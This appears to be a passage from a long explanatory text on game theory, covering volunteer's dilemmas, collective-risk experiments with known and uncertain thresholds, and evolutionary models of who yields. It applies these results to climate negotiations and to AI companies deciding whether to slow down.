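Hiding players' costs from one another can encourage them to yield, but it also makes it harder to agree on who should. In half of Healy and Pate's sessions, players knew their own cost, $0.20 or $0.60, but not the costs of the others. In the cutoff equilibrium for pairs, players with the low cost yield and players with the high cost hold out. Both players therefore yield in a quarter of pairs, and neither yields in another quarter. Across groups of both sizes, hiding the costs raised the average rate of yielding from 37.5% to 46.5%, other things equal. The groups were no better off, because players often duplicated one another's effort.

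Communication could reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose a neighbour goes door to door asking who would be willing to call, then picks one of those who offer at random. People are more willing to offer than to call outright, since somebody else may be picked. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and b = 1, the chance that nobody offers is 17% in a pair and 7% in a group of ten. If the neighbour doesn't ask, the chance that nobody calls is 25% in a pair and 14% in a group of ten.

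In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey looked for the best arrangement in which members have reason to report their costs honestly and follow instructions. They found that for large groups, a simple organisation based on volunteers does almost as well as the best possible one. Organisation helps most when an unorganised group would have almost no chance of success.

The door-to-door question works only if the neighbour will not come back. If he will ask again when nobody offers, each household has a reason to stay quiet the first time. The households are then in a waiting game like the one Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff analysed in 1984, where each player's wait depends on his own cost and his beliefs about the others' costs.

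A group with some authority over its members could use the rules that Goldlücke and Tröger propose in *The multiple-volunteers principle*. These rules give an unpleasant task to a volunteer if enough people volunteer, and otherwise to someone who did not volunteer, so staying silent is no longer a sure way to avoid the task. The rules are of little use when nobody can compel the players to follow them.

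### Hidden resolve

A player's resolve is his willingness to suffer the bad outcome rather than yield. Some drivers in chicken might prefer a crash to the shame of swerving. If Column believes Row is one of them, Column will swerve, so Row gains from being thought fearless whether or not he is. A timid driver therefore has as much reason as a fearless one to say he will never swerve, and a sensible opponent learns nothing from hearing it. The household that pretended its telephone was broken had the same motive.

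Actions can be more convincing than words, which makes bluffing through them dangerous. Suppose two households on a street expect two blackouts, with b = 5 and c = 1. If exactly one household calls in the first blackout, both assume that it is the willing one and will call again in the second. If both call or neither does, they learn nothing about who is willing and play the usual mixed equilibrium in the second.

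A household that calls in the first blackout gets 4 now and 4, on average, in the second. One that stays silent gets 5 both times if its neighbour calls. If the neighbour is also silent, it gets nothing now and an average of 4 later. With q as the chance that the neighbour is silent, the household is indifferent when

8 = 10(1 − q) + 4q,

so q is one third. Without a reputation to protect, it would be one fifth. The chance that nobody calls in the first blackout therefore rises from 4% to 11%. Economists call this kind of imitation pooling: willing households stay silent in order to look like unwilling ones.

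The second blackout is a little safer than usual because the households have often settled who will call, but bluffing still raises the expected number of dark evenings over the two blackouts from 0.08 to 0.13. Each household's expected total payoff is 8, the same as without bluffing, so again only outsiders are worse off.

If two drivers both pretend to be fearless and each believes the other's bluff, both swerve. They crash when each expects his own bluff to work but doesn't believe the other's. A public commitment to hold out differs from a bluff because it changes what a player would lose by yielding, and it need not deceive anyone.

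### Not knowing how many others there are

A witness to an accident may not know whether anybody else has seen it. Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, replaced the fixed group size in the equilibrium condition with an average over the possible sizes. If h(n) is the probability that the group has n members, a player is indifferent when

r = h(1) + h(2) × q + h(3) × q² + h(4) × q³ + …

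They proved that spreading out the possible group sizes around the same average never makes players yield less, and usually makes them yield more. This is because a player's chance of being pivotal rises more with two fewer players than it falls with two more. With r = 0.4, members of a group of three yield 37% of the time. If the group is equally likely to have one, three or five members, they yield 59% of the time. The players also can't leave the job to a particular person, since that person may not be there.

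Their experiment had 438 participants in Bonn, each of whom made one decision. A success was worth €10 to each group member, and yielding cost €4 or €5. Participants set their own probability of yielding by choosing how many of the 100 balls in a virtual urn would be blue.

| Possible group sizes | Equilibrium, €4 | Equilibrium, €5 | Observed, both costs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 29% | 41% |
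| 2, 3 or 4 | 39% | 31% | 53% |
| 1, 3 or 5 | 59% | 39% | 61% |

Uncertainty increased yielding, but probably not for the reason the theory gives. The equilibrium rate hardly changes between the first two rows and jumps in the third, whereas participants responded most to whether there was any uncertainty at all. Participants who thought it more likely that nobody else would yield were less willing to yield themselves, though a selfish player would be more willing. Hillenbrand and Winter suggest that not knowing the group's size may have drawn participants' attention to what was good for the group, but they describe this as exploratory. They also cite a 2004 experiment by Winton Au in which uncertainty about group size reduced yielding. In that experiment more than one player had to yield, so a player could fear that the group was too small to succeed.

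The theoretical result also depends on how the uncertainty about group size arises. Hillenbrand and Winter drew one group size for a whole session, so participants could not infer anything about it from taking part. Real witnesses can, because larger groups contain more of the witnesses. If accidents with one, three and five witnesses are equally common, five out of every nine witnesses are in a group of five. A witness who allows for this should expect more fellow witnesses, and with r = 0.4 he helps only 31% of the time, less than in a group known to have three members. Nobody helps in 40% of such accidents, compared with 25% when there are always three witnesses. Much of the increase comes from lone witnesses, who sometimes don't help because they think others may be present.

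## Collective-risk experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Players may also not know how much restraint is enough. Households that share a water tank in a drought could all agree to save water without knowing how much is left. Experimenters have studied this problem with the collective-risk game, in which a group must pay a target sum into a common account over several rounds. If the group falls short, its members lose their remaining money with a stated probability. Players choose how much to pay, so they can yield a little or a lot, and the target replaces the fixed number of players who must yield.

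### A known target

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six players received €40 each and paid in €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. The target was €120, an average of €2 per player per round. If the group reached it, each player kept the money they had not paid in, and the €120 paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group missed it, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the version of the game.

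| Chance of loss if the group misses | Groups that reached the target | Each player's payoff if all pay €20 | Each player's average payoff if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

When the risk was 10%, missing the target was sensible because players did better by keeping their money. At 50%, reaching the target and missing it were equally good on average, though a cautious person would prefer the certain €20. Everyone clearly gained from success only at 90%, and half the groups still failed.

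Those groups narrowly missed the target, which is the most expensive way to fail. If six players collect €114, each has paid €19 and has a one-in-ten chance of keeping the other €21, for an expected payoff of €2.10. If they had all paid nothing, each would have had an expected payoff of €4.

Seeing the game as a form of chicken helps explain the near misses. If five players pay €24 each, the sixth can pay nothing and keep his whole €40, and the other five are still far better off than if the group had failed. Each player can therefore hope that the others will make up for what he holds back. But nobody can pay more than €4 in a round, so a group that waits too long cannot catch up.

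### An unknown threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared uncertainty about the size of the loss with uncertainty about the threshold. In their experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Players first made nonbinding proposals for a group target and nonbinding pledges of their own contributions. They then all contributed once, at the same time.

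With a known threshold of 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of ten groups gave fewer than 100 and were certain to lose, and the tenth still had a 93% chance of losing. Groups that were uncertain about both the loss and the threshold did about as badly.

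Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players give 15 each, so the group needs 15 more from the tenth player. His chips would cost him €6, and he would get €0.75 of that back. By giving nothing, he would save €5.25 but lose €15. He would still do best to give if the loss were only €10, so uncertainty about the loss does not change his choice.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. The group is sure to be safe only if everybody gives all 20 chips. A player who keeps his ten expensive chips saves €9.50, after subtracting the €0.50 they would have earned him. This raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which costs him €1.50 on average. He gains €8, while each of the other nine loses €2. If all ten players do this, the group gives 100 chips and disaster is certain. Giving even the cheap chips then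 loses money, since each costs €0.10 and returns €0.05 to the giver.

More generally, an expensive chip costs its giver €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the possible thresholds span w chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to him. Giving pays if

15/w ≥ 0.95, which means w ≤ 15.8.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this dividing line by adding three narrower ranges. The first and last rows of the table repeat results from their earlier experiment.

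| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its giver | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips given by a group | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

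Behaviour changed sharply when the threshold range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the formula predicts. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. In the 140–160 version, no group had any chance, although one gave 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

This is good evidence that players respond to how likely they are to be pivotal. But whether a vague threshold defeats cooperation also depends on how much each player stands to lose. If the loss were €100 instead of €15, giving would be worthwhile for any range up to about 105 chips wide, and full cooperation would be an equilibrium even with a threshold between 100 and 200. Only a player's own loss counts here, so a disaster that mostly hurts outsiders would not widen the range over which giving is worthwhile.

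Everyone paying nothing is always an equilibrium too, even with a known threshold, because one player cannot reach 150 alone. Barrett and Dannenberg think groups avoid this outcome when they can communicate, and they call success with a known threshold "virtually assured", which is a little strong. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player gave far less than he had pledged, and when everyone else gives exactly enough, one such player can make the group miss the threshold.

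Their players also had better terms than Milinski's, which may partly explain the higher success rate. Giving a fair share cost about €5 and prevented a loss of €15, whereas Milinski's players had to pay €20 to avoid an average loss of €36.

### Repeated play and early warnings

Players who give only once cannot react to what others have done. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) returned to Milinski's ten rounds and groups of six, with proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed the threshold. Their larger experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, had 750 online participants in groups of five and varied how much the group had to pay. The table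 shows how many groups paid at least the average threshold.

| Average threshold | Share of the group's money | Reached it when the threshold was known | Reached it when the threshold was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | Half | 90% | 30% (range 0–240) |
| 100 tokens | Half | 100% | 80% (range 50–150) |
| 150 tokens | Three quarters | 64% | 28% (range 100–200) |

Uncertainty again did harm in the first and third rows, but in the second row the harm was small and total payments did not differ significantly. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that this was because their range of possible thresholds was narrower than in earlier repeated games. The 80% figure also overstates how safe those groups were, since a group that pays exactly 100 tokens when the threshold lies between 50 and 150 still has about a 50% chance of disaster.

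In the third row, more than a third of groups failed to reach the threshold even though they knew exactly what it was. Reaching it took three quarters of their money. Knowing the threshold can make each player pivotal, but it doesn't reduce the amount they have to give up.

Both experiments also tested whether better information halfway through could help groups succeed. In the first, 70% of groups reached $120 after a warning that narrowed the range from 0–240 to 108–132, compared with 30% of groups that got no warning. With ten groups in each condition, this difference could be due to chance. After a warning that narrowed the range only to 84–156, 40% of groups reached $120.

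In the second experiment, groups also learned from the warning that the average threshold was 150 tokens instead of 100. They contributed much more after hearing it, but only 28% or 36% of them reached 150, depending on how precise the warning was. Five players could contribute at most 100 tokens in the remaining five rounds, so a group that had contributed 50 by the halfway point, and was on course for the old target, could reach 150 only if every member contributed the maximum every time.

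Players may also be unsure of the deadline. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020), groups of six did not know which round would be the last. This uncertainty encouraged players to reciprocate one another's behaviour, but it also polarised them.

### Unequal players

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) used Milinski's game with a 50% chance of loss, but had a computer make everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In the equal version, each player paid €2 a round. In the unequal version, three "poor" players paid €4 a round and three "rich" players paid nothing, which left the poor with €28 and the rich with €40. In half of the groups, players also announced what they planned to pay, before the fourth round and after the seventh.

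| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Successful groups removed the inequality by the end, when their rich and poor members had each paid about €20 in total. This required the rich to pay far more in the later rounds. In the fourth round, the rich paid an average of €3.17 in groups that succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. These early payments may have persuaded the poor to keep paying, but generous groups may also have just started higher and continued to pay more.

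Players' views of what was fair tended to favour themselves. When asked whether the rich should pay more in the later rounds, 90% of the poor agreed, but only 62% of the rich did. Agreeing on who should pay was harder than in the unequal volunteer's dilemmas, where players could often tell who should act because one of them had a low cost. Here several players had to pay, and each side could think of a fair share that favoured itself.

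Redistribution does not always occur. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players received between €20 and €60 and shared the effort unjustly. In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, the poor also contributed disproportionately. A group can therefore reach its target by relying on its poorest members to contribute more than their fair share.

### Interim pledges

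Pledges seem to have helped in Tavoni's experiment. Across the equal and unequal versions, 13 of 20 groups with pledges succeeded, compared with 7 of 20 without. Tavoni and colleagues call the increase dramatic, but if pledges had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still arise by chance about one time in nine. The pledges were at least sincere. In groups with an equal start, players said after the seventh round that they would pay a total of €29.60 in the last three rounds, and they paid €30.

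Whether players keep their pledges depends on what they gain by breaking them. In the Barrett and Dannenberg experiments, nearly all players kept their pledges when the threshold was known, but fewer than one in five did when they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200. Yet the average pledge was slightly higher under the uncertain threshold, 15.8 chips compared with 14.7. Players facing that uncertainty mostly used pledges to encourage others to give. A generous pledge is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless breaking it would hurt the player who made it.

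*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) found that reviewing pledges was more likely to affect targets and pledges than contributions, and that any increase in contributions was relatively small. Later pledges may still be useful as forecasts. In the larger experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, pledges made before the sixth round predicted a group's total payments, but pledges made before the first round did not. By the sixth round, however, players had already made half their payments.

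Another option is to require an interim payment. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski's group in which players had to reach an intermediate threshold by the game's midpoint. Payments rose before the midpoint and then dropped sharply, but groups became modestly more likely to reach the final target. Treaty clauses go further by making one party's obligation depend on what others do.

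### Group size

These experiments provide much less evidence about group size than the volunteer's dilemma experiments do. Barrett and Dannenberg used groups of ten partly because they expected more free riding and worse coordination in larger groups, yet 18 of their 20 groups with a known threshold succeeded. Comparing these groups with Milinski's groups of six cannot isolate the effect of size, because Milinski's groups had different payoffs and could not make pledges.

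*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* examined group size and communication together, and its findings on communication were clearer. Groups did better when players could share their mood and expectations. This did not change how committed free riders behaved, but it helped the more public-spirited players keep contributing after their group had fallen behind. Evolutionary models of collective risk make more definite predictions about group size.

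### Differences from real dangers

Milinski's players could lose at most €40, and most groups in these experiments had five, six or ten members. People may be more careful when they could lose a livelihood or a life, but yielding may then also require a much larger sacrifice. The experimenters told players that a threshold existed and, where it was uncertain, the exact odds of each possible value. Governments arguing about the climate, or companies arguing about AI, may disagree about whether a threshold exists.

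In the repeated games, every player could see every payment, so the others could tell when a player fell behind on his pledge and respond in the next round. If restraint is hard to observe, a group may not learn that somebody held out until after it has missed the threshold.

For competitors, the most important thing these games leave out is that a player can profit from a rival's restraint beyond the safety and small payments it brings everybody. A company that slows down may lose customers to one that does not. Suppose giving an expensive chip in Barrett and Dannenberg's game also transferred €0.60 from the giver to his rivals. The chip would then cost him €1.55 instead of €0.95, and the widest threshold range at which giving pays would shrink from 15.8 chips to 9.7. Even the 145–155 version, in which four groups made themselves completely safe, would become a prisoner's dilemma.

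## Evolutionary models of yielders and holdouts

In evolutionary models, players yield or hold out by habit rather than by working out their best choice. A habit spreads if the players who have it earn more than average. Biologists use these models for animals that inherit their behaviour, and the same equations can also describe people who copy those doing well.

Consider a large population in which a share x yields and the rest hold out. Its members repeatedly form random groups of n and play the game. Now and then a player compares his average payoff with that of another player chosen at random. If the other is doing better, he may copy him, and the bigger the difference, the more likely he is to do so. The share of yielders then changes at a rate proportional to

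x(1 − x) × (yielders' average payoff − holdouts' average payoff).

This rule is called replicator dynamics. The factor x(1 − x) appears because copying changes nothing unless a yielder and a holdout compare themselves with each other.

### Why yielders gain when they are rare

Chicken often appears in this literature as the snowdrift game. Drivers stuck at a crossroads blocked by snow can each shovel or stay in the car. If any of them shovels, everyone gets home, which is worth b, and those who shovelled split the work c equally. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions*, applied replicator dynamics to this game for groups of any size.

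Suppose groups have ten drivers, getting home is worth b = 5, and the work of clearing the road takes away c = 1, split equally among those who shovel. If 10% of the population shovels, a driver who stays in his car gets home 61% of the time and has an average payoff of 3.06. A driver who shovels always gets home and averages 4.35 after his share of the work, so shovelling spreads. If half the population shovels, drivers who stay in their cars nearly always get home and average 4.99, against 4.80 for those who shovel, so shovelling declines. The two payoffs are equal at a point between 10% and 50%, and the population returns to that point after a small disturbance.

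To find it, note that a holdout averages b[1 − (1−x)^(n−1)], as in the one-shot game. A group does the work, at a total cost of c, whenever it contains at least one yielder, which has probability 1 − (1−x)^n. It contains nx yielders on average, so each yielder's average share of the cost is c[1 − (1−x)^n]/(nx). The payoffs are equal when

b(1−x)^(n−1) = c[1 − (1−x)^n]/(nx).

Weesie and Franzen's mixed equilibrium with shared costs satisfies the same equation, with the probability of yielding in place of x. The equation has no simple solution for large groups, but you can solve it quickly by trying different values of x. The table shows this for r = 0.2, with both sides of the equation divided by b.

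| Group size | Share who yield | Left side | Right side | Yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 0.130 | 0.092 | Spreads |
| 5 | 46.4% | 0.082 | 0.082 | Is stable |
| 5 | 50% | 0.063 | 0.078 | Declines |
| 10 | 20% | 0.134 | 0.089 | Spreads |
| 10 | 24.9% | 0.076 | 0.076 | Is stable |
| 10 | 30% | 0.040 | 0.065 | Declines |

Groups therefore fail as often as in Weesie and Franzen's game, and the group-size paradox still holds. In the evolutionary model, players don't need to know very accurately how often the others yield, which was one doubt about the mixed equilibrium, because copying moves the population towards the equilibrium rate. But copying doesn't lead to the best outcome. In groups of ten, the population settles at an average payoff of 4.62, whereas it would get 4.9 if everybody shovelled.

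Zheng and colleagues' computer simulations, with 2,000 to 5,000 players, agreed with the equation. But their shortcut formula for very large groups holds only when r is close to 1, as Fontanari and Santos (2024) show in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*. At r = 0.2, the formula gives an average of 0.9 yielders per group, but the correct average is 2.7.

Fontanari and Santos also let players move in and out of groups, so that some are alone part of the time. A driver who is alone has to shovel or stay stuck, so one who always holds out stays stuck whenever he is alone. With b = 5 and c = 1, if drivers are always either alone or in pairs, holding out disappears once they are alone more than one time in nine. This result assumes that players can't adapt their behaviour to the situation. A real driver could shovel when he was alone and still leave the work to others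 when he had company.

### A critical share of yielders

Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, added a threshold of at least k players who must yield, as when a village needs a minimum number of people to fill sandbags before a flood. If fewer than k yield, each of them still loses c/k and gets no benefit.

Suppose groups have five members, three must yield, b = 5 and c = 3, so that each of three yielders loses 1. Yielding then declines if less than 24% of the population yields. Above that share, the population moves to a stable mix in which 81% yield. The critical share is about the same as the tipping point in the one-shot game with unshared costs, but more players yield in the stable mix than in that game. Souza and colleagues found that a higher threshold raises both the share of yielders in the stable mix and the critical share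 needed to reach it.

A demanding threshold can nevertheless make restraint possible where a moderate one does not. In *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, De Jaegher (2020) studied the version in which every yielder bears the full c. In groups of seven, a player's chance of being pivotal peaks at about 40% if two or six must yield, but at only about 31% if four must. With a cost ratio of 0.35, yielding therefore always dies out when the threshold is four. It can survive when the threshold is six, but only if at least about 74% of the population is already yielding.

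The same pattern appears in the collective-risk game. In *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, Santos and Pacheco (2011) let players contribute either a fixed part of their money or nothing. The table shows results calculated from this model for groups of six in which three must contribute 10% of their money.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Critical share of yielders | Stable share of yielders |
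|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 74% |
| 75% | 15% | 70% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 25% | None | 0% |

At a risk of 25%, contributing dies out from any starting point, even though it costs a player only a tenth of their money. Santos and Pacheco treat the risk as fixed. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* drops this assumption, on the grounds that countries' perception of the risk should change as their policies do.

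In simulations with a population of 50, Santos and Pacheco found that people contributed more when groups were small, whether the threshold was two players or half the group. They conclude that regional climate agreements may work better than world summits. However, their model assumes that a small group that meets its own target escapes its own loss. If there is a single worldwide threshold, a region that does its part can still suffer because other regions did not.

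### Relatives and rewards

Animals in a group are often related, and an animal that helps its relatives survive also helps to pass on genes that they share. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, added this to the volunteer's dilemma. Let R measure relatedness, from 0 for strangers through one half for full siblings to 1 for clones. In equilibrium,

q^(n−1) = r / [1 + R(n−1)].

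For clones the right-hand side is r/n, so they yield as often as players who follow Hofstadter's superrational rule.

With r = 0.2, full siblings fail 1.8% of the time in pairs, 3.4% in groups of five, 2.5% in groups of ten and 0.7% in groups of fifty. If the harm to each member stays the same as the group grows, the paradox therefore holds only in small families. If that harm shrinks, Archetti finds that failure is usually least likely at an intermediate size. Groups tend to outgrow that size because each animal does better in a larger group.

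Relatedness may also help yielding get started in threshold games. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* studies these games when similar people tend to end up in the same groups.

Strangers might yield for a reward instead. In *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (Chen, Gross and Dieckmann, 2013), the yielders in each group split a fixed reward. A lone yielder receives all of it, so a reward slightly larger than c is enough to ensure that not everybody holds out. Chen and colleagues call shared rewarding remarkably effective, but too few people may yield when a group needs more than one yielder.

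Suppose groups have ten members, six must yield, b = 5, and each yielder gives up c = 1. Without a reward, yielding dies out if less than 44% of the population yields at the start. A reward of 2 per group moves a population of holdouts to a stable mix in which 19% yield, and groups then reach the threshold less than once in a hundred times. With a reward of 2.2, the share of yielders climbs past this level to 73%, and groups succeed about nine times in ten. An organiser who tried only the smaller reward might wrongly conclude that rewards don't work.

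Chen and colleagues also found that, at intermediate rewards, the share of yielders can jump as groups grow and stay high after the groups shrink back to their old size.

### When the whole population is one group

A yielder always does worse than the holdouts in the same group, since they get the same benefit without giving anything up. Yielding can spread only because players also compare themselves with members of other groups, and groups with no yielders do badly. If the whole population plays in a single group, the holdouts always look more successful.

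Souza and colleagues showed this with a population of 50. As groups grew from 10 members towards 50, the range over which yielders had an advantage shrank, and eventually they had none, however large the benefit. They call the effect "spite", after work by the biologist W. D. Hamilton. A player can get ahead of the others by refusing to provide a benefit he would have enjoyed himself, because they lose more than he does.

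For example, take a volunteer's dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, in which the group is the whole population. Every so often one player leaves, and a newcomer copies someone in the group, with probability proportional to that player's payoff. Very rarely, a newcomer tries the other behaviour instead. While both kinds are present, a holdout earns 5 and a yielder earns 4, so each holdout is 5/4 times as likely to be copied as each yielder. In the long run, the group is nearly always all yielders or all holdouts, and the odds favour holdouts by (5/4)^(n−1) to 1.

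| Players | Time with nobody yielding | Failure in the one-shot mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 4% |
| 5 | 71% | 13% |
| 10 | 88% | 17% |

Raising b relative to c helps surprisingly little. Even when b is a hundred times c, a group of ten has no yielders 52% of the time. The holdouts' relative lead over the yielders is then tiny, but newcomers don't consider how yielding themselves would change the outcome.

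Contribution can remain common even in a small population. When Santos and Pacheco drew groups of six from a population of 50, occasional random changes in behaviour helped. At high risk, these changes carried the population past the critical share of contributors, and most players contributed most of the time.

### Copying among a few firms

Firms copy successful rivals, and investors can move money from a firm that is losing ground to one that is gaining it. Either process could make holding out more common. But a handful of firms in one market, facing one shared danger, resemble the single group much more than the large population. They have no comparable industry to observe where every firm held out and suffered for it. Researchers have used evolutionary models to study safety commitments among AI developers, and in those models it also matters whether developers judge themselves against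 their direct rivals.

Firms can also think ahead, which players in these models cannot. A firm that expects no rival to yield, and would lose more from the disaster than from yielding, has a reason to yield even if its rivals will profit more than it does. But its managers may not be able to act on that reason when investors judge them by market share. Firms also don't have to copy others. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) models players who compare their results with a target of their own. In the snowdrift game, this kind of learning favoured yielding less than copying did, and yielding was still harder to sustain in larger groups.

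Random matching fits firms worst of all, because the same few rivals meet year after year and can respond to one another's past choices. *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds* (2021) analyses a repeated snowdrift game and finds conditions under which a single player can link the other players' average payoff to its own. A firm with such influence could make holding out less profitable for its rivals, which no member of a large, randomly mixed population can do.

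Players who learn from results also need to see holding out fail. In the snowdrift game, holdouts often get stuck in the snow, so others stop copying them. But if an unprotected group suffers a disaster in only one round out of a hundred, holdouts will usually do better than yielders for dozens of rounds. If the first disaster also ends the game, no players remain who could learn from it and copy the yielders.

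## Ways of settling who yields

Copying can settle what share of a population yields, but not which players do. If only one player needs to yield, drawing a name from a hat is a simple way to choose who.

### A public lottery

Suppose ten households hold a public draw, and the one whose name comes up must phone to report the next blackout. As before, b = 5 and c = 1. The draw picks one of the street's ten pure equilibria, in which the caller gets 4 and the others get 5. No household gains by ignoring the result, so someone always calls. Before the draw, each household has a one-in-ten chance of having to call, so its expected payoff is 4.9. With n players, each expects b − c/n, compared with b − c in the mixed equilibrium.

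The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium in 1974. In it, each player follows a shared signal, and none gains by ignoring it if the others follow it. Traffic lights work this way. In the two-driver game of chicken, tossing a coin to decide who swerves would eliminate crashes and raise each driver's average payoff from −0.1 to 0.

The lottery ensures that exactly one household calls in each blackout, without making anybody more willing to yield. Each household calls 10% of the time under the lottery, compared with 16% in the mixed equilibrium. If all ten called 10% of the time independently, the street would stay dark in 35% of blackouts. The lottery also removes the group-size paradox, since the failure probability is zero for any n. Each household's expected payoff rises from 4.5 on a street of two to 4.9 on a street of ten.

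The draw must be final, though. If a refusal led to a new draw among all ten, each household named in turn could refuse and expect about 4.9 instead of 4.

There must also be only one draw. Suppose two neighbours each hold one, and every household is equally likely to trust either. The draws name different households nine times in ten. In a quarter of those cases, each named household trusts the draw that named the other, so neither calls. Overall, the street stays dark 22.5% of the time, which is worse than the 17% with no lottery.

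### Differences that single somebody out

A visible difference between players can settle who yields, as a lottery would, without anyone having to organise one. In *Take one for the team!*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2016) ask how a norm can arise among people who cannot communicate. They argue that punishment cannot fully explain it, because people can punish departures from a pattern of behaviour only once the pattern exists. In the experiments on unequal costs, groups often left the job to one member who was clearly the strongest. Przepiorka and Diekmann found this even in groups of five.

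The strongest player is harder to pick out when several are strong. Ward (1987), in *The Risks of a Reputation for Toughness*, makes this point about industries that lobby governments. Olson had expected an industry to be effective if it contained a firm willing to pay for all the lobbying itself. But if two firms are willing, they are playing chicken with each other, and each may wait for the other to pay.

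Near ties become more common as a group grows. If the costs of n players are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between the lowest and the second lowest is 1/(n+1), which is 0.33 for two players, 0.09 for ten and 0.02 for fifty. Players may also disagree about which difference matters. The household with the most to lose from a blackout may not be the one that can call most easily, and each will favour the rule that makes the other call.

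### Taking turns and moving in order

If blackouts keep happening, the households can take turns calling. This needs no punishment, because a household whose turn it is gets 4 by calling and 0 by refusing, even in the last blackout. A household might still refuse once in the hope that its neighbours will stop relying on it. Refusing loses it 4, and each later turn it avoids saves it 1. If the neighbours give in immediately, it breaks even after eight blackouts on a street of two and after forty on a street of ten. Rotation is therefore less vulnerable to this bluff in larger groups, provided that everyone remembers whose turn it is.

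Strict rotation wastes effort when costs change from one occasion to the next. *Taking turns* (Leo, 2017) studied pairs who took turns at a regular task but sometimes swapped when one of them was busy, and found this surprisingly efficient, even compared with schemes that use payments. *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Kloosterman and Mago, 2023) also studied pairs, and found that most took turns when their costs were equal. When costs were unequal, the player with the lower cost was more likely to volunteer, but behaviour was less orderly. If the same player always had the higher cost, behaviour varied widely between pairs, perhaps because fairness favours alternating while efficiency favours leaving every turn to the lower-cost player.

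Three-person groups had similar trouble. *Path of intertemporal cooperation and limits to turn-taking behavior* (2019) reports that players took turns perfectly only when costs were equal, and seldom took turns when it was inefficient. Turn-taking cannot help with a danger that arises only once, because whoever yields never gets a turn to hold out.

A known order of moves can settle who calls, even in a single blackout. Suppose the ten households decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones did. If nobody has called when the last household's turn comes, it will call, since 4 is better than 0. The nine households before it can foresee this and stay silent, so the last household always calls.

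Everyone will want to go early, so the households must first agree on the order. If the last household is away, nobody is left to act. There is little evidence on fixed orders. The three-person experiments found that a timed procedure for contributing reduced coordination failures, but they did not test whether players leave the job to whoever moves last.

### Announcements and offers

Players can also coordinate by talking. Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they are free to send and do not bind the sender. In a volunteer's dilemma, a promise to yield is fairly credible, because if the others believe it and hold out, the speaker does best to keep it.

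But a selfish speaker would rather not make that promise. Suppose one household on the street of ten can announce its plan. If it says it will call, it gets 4. If it says it won't and the others believe it, the other nine play the usual mixed equilibrium among themselves and fail 16.4% of the time, barely less than the 16.7% without an announcement. The speaker then expects 4.18. On a street of two, the same refusal would make the neighbour certain to call, so the street would never stay dark.

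If all ten households speak at once, a selfish household still does best to refuse. Saying "I will" gives it 4 whatever the others say, while "I won't" gives it at least 4, and more if another household offers. They would all refuse, and still not have settled who will volunteer.

People do better with talk than this reasoning implies. In *More than words*, Feldhaus and Stauf (2015) let one player say whether she intended to volunteer. Her message strongly affected what she and the others did, and the players' efficiency increased. The paper's theory allows for this because the game has equilibria in which identical players yield at different rates, and a message can point to one of them. One-way talk requires the group to agree on who speaks.

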